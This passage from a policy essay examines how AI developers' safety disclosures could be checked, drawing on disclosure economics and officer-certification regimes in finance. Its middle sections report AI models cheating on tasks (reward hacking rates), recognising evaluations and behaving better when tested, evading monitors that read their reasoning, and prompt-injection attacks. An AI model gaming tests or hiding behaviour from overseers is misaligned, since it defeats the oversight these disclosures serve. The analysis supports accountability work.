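Investors can also all misjudge a risk at the same time. O'Connor-Close and Austin, who defend market discipline, accept that markets may be better at comparing the risks of different companies than at judging the overall level of risk. Before the 2008 crisis, investors largely ignored warning signs in American mortgages until rating agencies downgraded more than 1,000 top-rated securities in July 2007. If every AI developer underestimates the same danger, an investor who compares their reports will see nothing unusual.

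An insurer has money at stake and can pay experts to read disclosures. It can raise its price, require safeguards or refuse to sell a policy. Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial property owners who installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Insuring AI is harder, because thousands of businesses may use the same model and one fault could produce claims from all of them at once. An insurer can protect itself by capping what it will pay, but the cap also limits its incentive to prevent harm. If it has promised a developer at most $1 billion, it loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion of harm or $2 trillion. Catastrophe bonds, which pass losses from a specified disaster to investors, could raise the cap but not remove it.

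### Staff, journalists and rivals

A developer's staff can compare its public statements with what they see at work. If a company announces that it monitors its AI agents continuously, an engineer who knows that the records have gaps can report a specific false statement. Staff can warn directors or regulators, refuse to do the work, or resign, which hurts a company that depends on scarce experts. They risk their jobs by speaking up, and those who own shares may also lose money. A stock-market listing could make them more or less willing to act, because it gives them a share price to protect but also lets them sell enough shares to afford to leave.

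Journalists have their reputations to lose and cannot punish a company themselves, but they can inform people who can. In the New Zealand survey, 32% of people said they would most likely find out about a bank's risks from the news, more than chose any other source. Brash told the Canadian senators that New Zealand newspapers had done little to compare banks. AI companies attract far more attention, and Reuters uncovered unannounced disputes over what evaluators could publish. But a break-in by AI agents makes a better story than a gradual decline in the quality of a company's tests, so press coverage is a poor safeguard against that kind of decline.

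Rivals are the outsiders best able to understand a technical disclosure. New Zealand's banks often lent to one another, so one bank's failure could cost its competitors money directly. An AI developer has less at stake when a competitor is careless, although a serious accident could damage public trust in the whole industry. A developer that reads a rival's disclosure can advertise its own better record or copy a safeguard that works, but it may also learn that it is falling behind and start cutting corners. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own. This would help careful companies learn from each other, but it would put little pressure on a company that preferred not to join.

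### Acting for people who never bought anything

Even if all these groups read every report, most victims of an AI catastrophe would be neither customers nor investors, unlike a bank's depositors, who risk their own savings. For example, a farmer who had never used a chatbot could die in an AI-assisted pandemic without ever having had an account to close or shares to sell in response to a disclosure.

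The best reply is that others can act on the farmer's behalf. A state attorney general can sue without having suffered any harm, and must answer to voters if a preventable disaster happens. Published promises make such a case easier because the attorney general can compare them with what the company did, as California is now doing in its suit against OpenAI. But an attorney general has many other duties and may not have the staff to study every developer's reports.

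Private litigants have lost, or fear losing, their health, property or relatives. They can seek compensation, but after a catastrophe they would face the obstacles Shavell described. Some nonprofits are trying to act earlier by asking a court to stop the development of the most advanced models. If courts accept such claims, plaintiffs could use disclosed risks as evidence before anyone is hurt. A developer would then have a reason to describe its risks less candidly.

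Voters share the danger and can elect legislators who will change the law, but few choose a candidate because of a developer's test results. Christensen and colleagues note that disasters have often triggered new mine-safety laws, including the one they studied, but a law passed after an AI catastrophe could come too late.

A regulator can act sooner if it has the right staff and powers. Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving safety information needs to be independent, keep the information secure, understand it, and have the resources and legal authority to respond. SB 53 gives California no authority to respond when a developer honestly discloses a high risk, but the FRONTIER Act would give the federal government some through emergency orders.

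Such a power would answer much of the objection about bystanders, because an official with a duty to protect them could act on a warning that customers and investors had ignored. It would also bring back a limit, since the official would have to decide how much risk is too much even if the law contained no number. The developer might not know what that limit was until it had exceeded it.

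## When outsiders need to be able to check the facts

Customers, investors and regulators have to believe a disclosure before they will act on it. In 1981 two economists showed that if a lie would come to light, even a seller with a mediocre product has a reason to publish the truth, and buyers can draw conclusions from silence. But buyers learn nothing from a seller's claims if nobody could detect a lie.

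### Apples, diamonds and the best ulcer doctor

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many are inside. He can leave the label blank or make it vague, but he can't lie, because buyers will count the apples later and hold him to the label. If he writes "at least six apples", a careful buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label is probably empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by writing the true number.

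Outsiders can easily check only some kinds of claim. An objective third party can weigh a diamond cheaply, but can't easily settle whether a product will "make the buyer happy". A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is also hard to refute, because he hasn't defined "best".

Grossman proposed that sellers offer a warranty against something easy to observe when quality is too hard to check. A buyer can't tell how well a factory built a car but can tell when the car breaks down. The buyer should be suspicious of a seller who won't offer a full warranty. AI providers' promises to cover their customers' losses work similarly, but only for losses the provider could afford to pay.

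Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about his product and may hide any of them but may not misstate them. The salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer, because the buyer assumes that anything hidden is bad. Milgrom pointed out that this requires a lot of the buyer, who must also be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

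Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If an AI developer runs 40 comparable safety tests and describes only the ten with the best results at launch, readers who know about all 40 can allow for the selection, but readers who think there were only 12 will judge the system far too favourably. A disclosure rule should therefore make developers list every test they ran, including those whose results stay confidential.

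### Five developers

Suppose five developers have safety scores from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. Customers know that there is one developer at each score but not which is which, and they treat a silent developer as having the average score of all the silent ones. The developers decide in turn whether to publish, starting with the safest. If customers can check the scores, this happens:

| Scores already published | Average of the silent developers | Next to publish |
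|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 5, 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1 | Nobody has anything to gain |

Economists call this unravelling. The last developer gains nothing by publishing, but its silence doesn't help either, because customers can work out its score.

If customers can't check the scores, the developer scoring 1 will claim a 5, and so will all the others. Customers will then ignore the claims and treat every developer as a 3. The safest developer loses the most, and it has less reason to pay for safety next year. A law against false statements helps only if someone can discover that a statement is false.

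Real markets often don't unravel. Dranove and Jin (2010) made the reasons one of the three main theoretical questions in their research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. One likely reason is that readers don't pay enough attention to be suspicious of silence. Most of the New Zealanders in Wilson's survey had never looked at a bank's disclosure statement, so they were unlikely to notice an omission.

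Smith shows in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that unravelling can also stop partway if publishing harms the developer. Suppose publishing a score also reveals trade secrets, a loss to each developer equal to 1.2 points. The developer scoring 5 still publishes, because it keeps 3.8 and would get only 3 by staying silent. The developer scoring 4 also publishes, because it keeps 2.8 and would get 2.5 by staying silent. But the developer scoring 3 would keep only 1.8 by publishing and gets 2 by staying silent, so it stays silent along with the two below it.

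Smith adds that managers volunteer bad news more often than these models predict, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. The theory is therefore a better guide to companies' incentives than to any one company's behaviour.

### Somewhere to hide

Managers sometimes withhold information even when publishing it would cost nothing. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why. In the one Smith's lecture describes, some managers have no information to publish but can't prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them.

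Suppose there are now ten developers. Five have test results, with scores from 1 to 5, and five never ran the test. Customers have no reason to think the untested developers are better or worse than average, so they count each as a 3. If the developers scoring 1 and 2 stay silent, the silent group has seven members, and their average is

(5 × 3 + 1 + 2) ÷ 7 = 18 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.57.

The developers scoring 1 and 2 do better by staying silent, while the one scoring 3 publishes because 3 is more than 2.57. No developer has a reason to change its decision, so disclosure stops there and the two most dangerous of the tested developers remain hidden.

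More generally, let p be the share of developers without results, μ the average score of all developers, s the share of tested developers that stay silent, and m the average score of those silent ones. Then

value of silence = [p × μ + (1 − p) × s × m] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × s].

In the example, p is 0.5, μ is 3, s is 0.4 and m is 1.5, which again gives 2.57. If only one developer in ten lacked results, customers would value a silent developer at about 1.71, and only the developer scoring 1 would stay silent. If every developer had to run the test and customers knew it, even that developer could not conceal its score by staying silent. Mandatory testing therefore makes voluntary disclosure work better, because customers know that a silent developer has a result.

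A law that requires developers to publish their test results but not to run tests can make matters worse. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will avoid testing and disclosing only if disclosure is mandatory. Under such a law, customers presume that a silent developer has run no test, so they treat its score as average. A developer that doesn't know its own score would also expect, on average, to be treated that way if it tested and published, so testing would cost money and gain it nothing. Without the law, customers would suspect a silent developer of hiding a bad result, which would give it a reason to test and prove them wrong.

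Who chooses the test also matters, and SB 53 lets each developer decide how to assess its models. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market when sellers choose the test. If a safety test passes every developer scoring 2 or more, and the average passing score is 3.5, customers will treat every developer that passes as a 3.5. A developer scoring 2 will then look as safe as one scoring 5. A regulator could make a pass more informative by raising the standard, or could require developers to publish their scores.

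All these models assume that a developer that has tested its AI system knows the true result. Larkfield did not, because its biology test was faulty, so outside checks are also useful for catching honest mistakes.

### Three kinds of disclosure

AI disclosures differ in who can test them.

| What the developer discloses | Examples | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of a released model | How often it cheats on a task; whether it refuses to help make a weapon | Anyone with an account |
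| Facts inside the company | How staff use unreleased models; what went wrong in training; who can copy the weights | Someone with access to logs, systems and staff |
| Judgements | The safeguards are adequate; the remaining risk is acceptable | Nobody can settle it, but experts can criticise the evidence if they see it |

The sentence "Our model is safe to release because it refuses dangerous requests and nobody has stolen it" combines three kinds of claim. Any customer can test whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but only someone with inside access can test whether it has been stolen. The conclusion that the model is safe to release is a judgement.

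### Testing released models for cheating

In early December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public tracker that compares AI models on 17 safety tests. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating. For example, an AI agent asked to fix a program might alter the test that checks the program instead of fixing the fault. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 4.1%. The rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

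Every model took the same test, so customers can compare the figures. If each developer had published a cheating rate from its own test, customers would learn very little from comparing one developer's 2% with another's 6%. The rankings also depend on what the test measures. Two of Google's newer models did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. A developer that could choose which result to publish might look excellent or terrible depending on its choice.

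Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls its findings. It created 12 of the tests with Nvidia, a possible conflict of interest because Nvidia also makes AI models. But one of Nvidia's models did worst of all on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time. Anyone who still suspected favouritism could devise similar scenarios and try them on the same models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* quotes a senior Gray Swan executive as saying that people in AI need evidence that "can be verified and challenged".

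A low cheating rate can still mean frequent cheating. Gray Swan warns that agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. An agent that had 100 chances a day and took 0.8% of them would cheat on slightly more than half of all days. Small differences between low rates may also be due to luck. If a tester ran 25 scenarios ten times each, 0.8% would be two cheating runs out of 250, and one more would raise the rate to 1.2%.

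Figures from different testers are much harder to compare. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 had a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That rate is about 18 times GPT-6.2 Astra's, but the tasks and rules were different, so it does not show that GPT-5.4 cheats 18 times as often. Results also depend on how cheating is detected. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures show what its transcript-analysis tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour.

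Outsiders can only partly check even a released model. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Each gave the other special access with relaxed safety filters for the tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. An ordinary customer has to test the model and its filters together, so can't tell how the model would behave if someone got around the filters. Anthropic soon withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests.

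Rivals also have a commercial motive to check one another. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) studies companies that test competitors' products hoping to get them blocked from sale. It finds that a regulator can rely on this testing, and only verify the evidence rivals bring, when an industry has a moderate number of competitors with strong brands and high quality. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. But rivals need a standard that a product can violate and a regulator that can block its sale, and the American state laws provide neither.

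### Models that recognise a test

Repeating a test normally makes its result more reliable, but not if the model detects the test each time and behaves better than usual.

Suppose a model cheats on 10% of real tasks. It recognises 92% of a tester's scenarios as tests and never cheats in those. In the other 8% it cheats at its usual rate, so the tester measures 8% of 10%, or 0.8%. Other testers with similar scenarios will get about the same result. Running more tests reduces the effect of chance, but the measured rate will still be less than a tenth of the true one.

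These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that they describe GPT-6.2 Astra, but the risk is real. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. This makes its good behaviour in tests harder to interpret, including its cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, which was the lowest of the models tested.

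Testers can look for clues in the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Thaman found that in 72% of the cheating episodes the model gave an explicit rationale in its reasoning. A model that writes "this looks like a test" is similarly easy to catch. But OpenAI also reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so this check may become less useful.

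A published capability score can also be too high. AISI points out that a model may appear to have solved a hard problem when it only found a loophole. Anyone who relies on a score therefore needs the transcripts too, to see how the model got it.

### Facts inside the company

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions for developers to answer about models that do sensitive work inside the company, including researching new AI systems, generating training data and maintaining the computers that run the models. The questions cover these models even if the company also sells them, because a public model can still do damage if it has privileged access.

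The questions cover what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how will it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

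One recommendation is a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its internal models changes significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators or trusted outside examiners would get the sensitive details.

Public disclosure would tell outsiders much more than they know now, but they couldn't check most of it. Suppose a company reports that experts review 80% of the changes its AI agents make to the training process. An outsider can't tell whether the true figure is 30%, or whether "review" means reading the code or clicking a button. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers could understate their risks if nobody else can check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak, partly because published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use if a claim later turns out to be false.

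That reason is convincing only if someone is likely to discover a false statement. Grossman's buyer always opens the box, but a false statement about internal use might never be discovered. Hugging Face could alert OpenAI to the attack by OpenAI's agents, but if the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own records, no outside victim would have raised the alarm. If a catastrophe is the first sign that a statement was false, the written record will help investigators but will come too late to protect the victims.

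Someone from outside therefore has to inspect the company directly. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of this risk across several companies. The earlier dispute over auditors' access to staff and records matters most for this kind of disclosure, because outsiders can't test it without that access.

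Companies may also ask fewer questions about their own practices if they have to publish the answers. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about internal oversight, and it resembles the problem Matthews and Postlewaite found with testing. The remedy is similar too, in that a regulator should require the company to carry out a specified review, not only to publish what it happens to know.

### Judgements

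Even an examiner with full access can't verify that a company's safeguards are adequate the way they can verify a log entry. ANZ's directors had much better support for their attestations about financial facts than for the one about whether the bank's risk systems were adequate.

In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI judged that the model had reached the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk but not the more serious "Critical" one. thezvi doubted that the model deserved the Critical label but was not confident about this. Two careful people could disagree about the same test results because the dispute is partly about how to interpret them.

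A developer can make a judgement easier to examine by stating the facts behind it. For example, it could replace "our monitoring is adequate" with "our monitor caught 47 of 50 planted attempts at sabotage, and staff looked at each alert within an hour". An examiner can verify both numbers. Whether 47 out of 50 is good enough remains a judgement, but critics can argue about a specific figure. The developer would also find it harder to keep calling its monitoring adequate if the figure fell to 35.

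### When a confidential check is enough

The theory does not require every reader to be able to check every claim. In Grossman's example, the buyer of a diamond doesn't need to own a scale, because an objective third party can weigh the stone and the seller has to take it back if it is too light. A confidential check by an auditor or regulator can serve the same purpose under four conditions. The examiner must be independent of the company. Someone with the power to order changes must receive the full findings. The standard must be clear enough that a second examiner would probably reach the same conclusion. And publishing the evidence must be likely to do real harm, since otherwise there is no good reason to keep it secret.

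Aviation software comes close to meeting all four. According to Kierans and colleagues, developers must document their work throughout the software's life, and American and European aviation authorities can audit the records and enforce the rules. Passengers don't need to read the records because officials read them and can act on what they find.

If any of these conditions fails, outsiders need to see more. The most important condition is probably the one about who can act. If a regulator can order a company to fix a problem, the regulator is the one who needs the evidence, but if the law relies on customers, investors or voters, they need evidence they can test or at least compare. SB 53's confidential summaries of internal-use risks go to officials who can do little about them, and the people who might put pressure on the company never see them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would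 make confidential reporting more useful, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

Publication also lets other experts notice if an examiner who depends on the company has been too lenient. Confidential repeat checks, like those in Gujarat, can serve the same purpose. Without them, the public should see as much of the examiner's evidence as is safe.

Claims that publication would be harmful need to be sorted by whom the secrecy protects. Hiding weak points in safeguards protects the public from attackers, but hiding how a company divides its computing power between projects mainly protects the company from its rivals. Some secrets can do both. Kolt and colleagues note that a technique for making a model behave as intended can be a safeguard and also make the model more capable. Many secrets also lose their value quickly. A company can publish a weakness after fixing it, and Charnock and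 colleagues suggest that details of how internal models relate to public ones could go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay.

Comparable figures are worth publishing because outsiders can use them to rank companies, and unravelling depends on such rankings. Figures that can't be compared may mislead people more than they inform them, but the solution is usually for a regulator to set a common test, not to let companies keep the figures secret. When a judgement has no common standard, a confidential examiner is also a weak check, because a different examiner might disagree. It is better to publish the reasoning and as much of the evidence as possible so that many experts can criticise it, as Cotra argues.

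### Three hard cases

The conditions are easy to apply to a chatbot's refusals, which anyone can test, or to a server's password rules, which nobody should publish, but harder when there are good reasons for both secrecy and publication.

A list of vulnerabilities in a company's monitoring is one such case. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Publishing the full details before Anthropic had fixed them could have helped an attacker, or even a misbehaving model that read about them, so the details clearly should be checked confidentially. But no official had the job of making sure that Anthropic fixed what METR found. Until an official has that job, a company in this position should publish how many vulnerabilities the examiner found, how serious they were, how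 many it has fixed and when the examiner tested the fixes. For example, it could report that the examiner found seven vulnerabilities in March and confirmed in May that six had been fixed. Outsiders could then ask about the remaining one, and an attacker would learn almost nothing useful.

It is harder to decide whether a developer should publish the share of its computing power that goes to its internal models. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose this share because a sharp rise could mean that AI is taking over more of the company's research. But publishing it could hurt the company by revealing its strategy, and could endanger the public if rivals that saw the share rise sped up their own research. Still, no American law limits how fast a company may automate its research, so a regulator that received the figure in confidence would have no rule to enforce. Only legislators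 could set such a limit, and they and their voters need some idea of what is happening.

The best compromise is to publish a range that an independent examiner has confirmed. If a company announced that the share had risen from 10–20% to 40–50% in six months, the public would learn the important fact without giving rivals many details. Some risk of a race would remain, but it seems worth accepting because rivals, unlike most legislators, can often guess at a change this large from hiring and new products.

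The last case is the claim that a released model rarely cheats. Public checking suits this claim well because anyone can run the tests, the figures are comparable, and publishing them helps attackers very little. But a model that recognises tests could pass every public check and still cheat on real tasks. The best evidence is in records of real use, which customers reasonably expect the developer to keep private. An independent examiner could study a random sample of those records in confidence and publish only the cheating rate. If a model cheated in 0.8% of public tests and 0.9% of real tasks, customers could rely on the public tests. If it cheated in 6% of real tasks, they would know that the public tests were missing most of the cheating.

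## What a director's or officer's signature changes

When outsiders can't check a company's statement about its internal practices, a law can require someone inside the company to vouch for it by name. The signature's value depends on how it changes the behaviour of the signer, the staff and the statement's readers.

### Four possible effects

Suppose the chief executive of a frontier developer must sign a statement that only 40 listed employees can copy its model weights. Before signing, she asks the head of security for proof, he asks the engineers, and they discover that a former contractor still has access. The signature also makes her responsible for the list, so nobody can later claim it was another department's job. If she knew about the contractor and signed anyway, prosecutors have a specific lie to show a jury. Customers may also believe the statement more readily because she took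 a personal risk by signing it.

Each effect would leave different evidence.

| Possible effect of a signature | What would show it at work |
|---|---|
| Prompts inquiry down the chain of command | Companies fix errors shortly before the signing date, or admit that they can't sign |
| Fixes who is responsible | After a failure, a regulator quickly identifies the person in charge, who faces consequences |
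| Makes a lie easier to punish | Courts convict people of signing falsely when prosecutors could not have proved a wider fraud |
| Signals confidence to the market | Share prices rise when officers sign, especially at companies that investors find hard to judge |

The United States provided a good test of the market signal in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom.

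### Share prices in the summer of 2002

On 27 June 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies, each with revenue above $1.2 billion, to swear that their accounts were accurate or explain under oath why they couldn't. The deadline for 688 of them was 14 August. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed that summer, extended certification to all listed companies.

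Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied those 688 companies and called certification a "non-event". Share prices did not react significantly when companies certified or when others missed the deadline. More than 95% had certified by then, and the rest were bankrupt or had well-publicised accounting problems. Haslem said the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad" (Yeager, 2007, *FSU researcher*).

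*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005) found a different result for banks, based on 40 banking groups that the order covered. Hirtle measured how far each share price moved beyond what its usual relationship with other bank shares would predict. On the day a bank certified, its shares gained only 0.2% to 0.3% on average, which could have been chance. But the first two banks to certify, on 31 July, gained more than 2%, and the shares of banks that had not yet certified also rose that day, perhaps because investors concluded that they would follow. Adding each bank's gain on 31 July to its gain on its own certification day gives 0.85% to 1%, or up to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion. The 25 next-largest banks, which the order did not cover, had no significant gain on those days.

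Hirtle thinks the gains arose because banks are opaque. An investor can visit a retailer's shops but can't easily judge whether a bank's business loans are sound. In her study, gains were larger at banks with more business and commercial property loans, more loans in default, and credit ratings that differed between two agencies.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why opacity could matter. Suppose investors think that 5 of 100 retailers have false accounts, and that every honest chief executive would sign but only one in five dishonest ones would dare to. Then 96 retailers sign, and the share of them with false accounts falls from 5% to about 1%. If investors think that 20 of 100 banks have false accounts, 84 sign and the share falls from 20% to about 5%, so the signatures remove much more doubt about the banks.

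Opacity is a good explanation for the differences among banks but a less certain one for the difference between banks and other companies. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) studied the same order and found that share prices rose, on average, at certifying companies in general. If that is right, part of the contrast between Hirtle and Bhattacharya and colleagues comes from their methods rather than anything special about banks. Hirtle also cites a study that found bank shares traded much like those of non-financial companies. She did not test another opaque industry, so some other feature of banks could explain the result.

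Investors may also learn less from a signature when every company has to provide one. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose officers certified voluntarily were less likely to use accounting choices that inflated their earnings. Honest companies may have been more willing to volunteer, in which case certification reflected their honesty rather than causing it.

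Hirtle also found a little evidence that certification had a lasting effect. Over the five quarters she examined after the order, analysts' earnings forecasts converged more for the certifying banks than for the other 25. Better internal procedures could explain this, but she could not observe them.

### The HealthSouth trial

HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation clinics, overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, later testified that in 2002 he had planned to quit rather than sign false accounts, because the new law carried long prison terms. He said the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, changed Smith's mind by describing plans to end the fraud (Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Finance Chief Says Scrushy Intimidated*). Smith signed on 14 August. Seven months later he became the first of 15 HealthSouth executives to plead guilty, and he admitted the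 false certification among other crimes (Los Angeles Times' *HealthSouth's Alleged Coverup Detailed*).

Smith's account is unusually direct evidence that having to sign can frighten someone who knows the truth. It also shows that a determined superior can easily overcome that fear. If Smith had resigned quietly, Scrushy could have looked for a more compliant replacement, and investors might never have learned why Smith left. A signature rule would work better if an officer who refused to sign had to tell the regulator why.

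Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the Act. In June 2005 a jury acquitted him of all 36 counts. His lawyers argued that subordinates had run the fraud and hidden it from him, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. Only one count concerned certification, and legal analysts told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that jurors could hardly convict on it if they rejected the others. If jurors doubted that Scrushy had tried to cheat shareholders, they would also doubt that he had knowingly certified false accounts.

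The signature gave prosecutors an extra charge, but they still had to prove what Scrushy knew. Smith also admitted taking part in the fraud, so his conviction does not show that the signature made punishment easier. After Scrushy's acquittal, a lawyer told The New York Sun that it remained an open question whether the government could prosecute an executive for knowingly filing a false certification (*Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*). Criminal convictions of chief executives for false certification alone appear to be very rare. This could mean that few executives sign what they know to be false, or that few of those who do face punishment.

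A crime that depends on knowledge also rewards executives who don't ask questions.

### New York's yearly cybersecurity filing

New York's Department of Financial Services can penalise a company for an inaccurate certification even when the signer did not lie. Its cybersecurity rules, in force since 2017, require the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses to maintain specific protections and submit a signed filing each year. A company must keep the documents supporting its filing for five years, according to Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, a guide for insurance agents.

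A company that has not materially complied must instead file an acknowledgement of noncompliance. According to Cooley's *NYDFS Refresher Series* (2026), the company must list every section of the rules that it has not met, explain how far it falls short, and either give a date for fixing the problems or confirm that it has fixed them. An officer who discovers a fault in March can therefore still sign a truthful filing in April. New Zealand's bank directors had no equivalent form, although a bank could publish a breach in its disclosure statement.

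The department first acted against a company for false certification in April 2021, according to Paul, Weiss (2021). The company, National Securities, paid $3 million. It had certified compliance even though it had not required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) and had not reported two data breaches.

First Unum, a life insurer, and its sister company paid $1.8 million the next month. Attackers had entered staff email accounts in 2018, when multi-factor authentication was only partly in place. They got in again in 2019 because a configuration mistake let some users bypass the authentication. The companies had certified full compliance for both periods. Linklaters' *NYDFS to covered entities* concedes that many people at large organisations would think such delays and mistakes reasonable, but reads the case as a warning that the department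 will not accept a false certification. It advises that preparing a certification should take "days of work, not hours".

Healthplex, which manages dental insurance, certified compliance for every year from 2018 to 2021. After a phishing attack exposed the data of tens of thousands of people, the New York Department of Financial Services called those certifications improper. Healthplex paid $2 million in 2025 and had to hire an independent auditor to examine its login controls, according to the National Law Review's *NYDFS Settles With Healthplex for $2 Million Over Inadequate Cybersecurity Measures* (2025).

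In all three cases the department discovered the false certification only after hackers had broken in. A company with equally poor security that was never hacked could have kept certifying. A routine examination exposed failures at Residential Mortgage Services, a lender that paid $1.5 million in 2021. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, the lender certified its compliance for 2019 while that examination was under way. It had not checked carefully enough before signing, even though examiners were reviewing its records.

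Cooley notes that a signer could be personally liable for a false statement, but in these settlements the companies paid. The cases show that a signed filing makes it easier to penalise a company, but not that the signer is penalised. They also can't show how many companies found and fixed a fault before signing. The department could help answer that by publishing how many companies acknowledge noncompliance each year, which faults they report and how quickly they fix them.

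The New York rules also give signers a standard for compliance, and enforcement cases clarify it. In August 2026, Order Express, a small money-transfer company, agreed to pay $250,000 over a risk assessment that did not consider the threats specific to its business or whether its existing controls were adequate. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) concludes that a generic assessment is unlikely to satisfy the rules. The case did not involve a false certification, but officers who sign in future will know more about what "adequate" means. AI developers have no comparable series of decisions.

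### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain focuses more on who is responsible than on what they sign. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016 for banks and later expanded to insurers and other financial firms. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes it as a shift from collective responsibility towards the individual accountability that was missing after the financial crisis.

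A firm must obtain a regulator's approval for each senior manager and give that person a written statement of responsibilities. It must also keep a map showing how those responsibilities fit together. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator doesn't need to find a false statement, so the manager can't avoid a penalty by saying little. Here, "certification" instead means the firm's yearly confirmation that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs.

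Suppose a bank's payment system fails for a week. Under a rule that punishes only false attestations, investigators would look for a signed statement that the system was sound and proof that the signer knew it was not. Under the British regime, they would look up who was responsible for the system and ask what that person had done to keep it working.

In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour, according to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the PRA surveyed only 120 firms, under 10% of those covered, as Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*. The firms were also answering their own regulator, and had little reason to tell it that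 an important rule had changed nothing. Everyone Reid interviewed about the regime asked to remain anonymous.

According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), the PRA regards the regime mainly as a tool for supervisors and acknowledges that enforcement cases take a long time. A supervisor who is worried about a bank's computer systems can use the map to find the right manager and demand an answer that week. This requires supervisors who understand the subject and ask questions. A law that named a responsible officer at each AI developer but gave no official the job of questioning them would lose most of this benefit.

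Britain is now simplifying the regime. After consultations in July 2025, regulators published final rules in April 2026. Most took effect two days later, and others followed in July and September, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SM&CR Phase 1 reforms* (2026). The government and regulators want to halve the regime's overall burden while keeping "robust individual accountability" (HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026)). The larger changes need legislation. Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026) reports that the plan would take the yearly recertification of less senior staff out of the statute so regulators could replace it with something more proportionate.

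These reforms suggest that British officials value clear responsibility more than yearly paperwork. They don't show which of the two affected behaviour, because Britain introduced them together.

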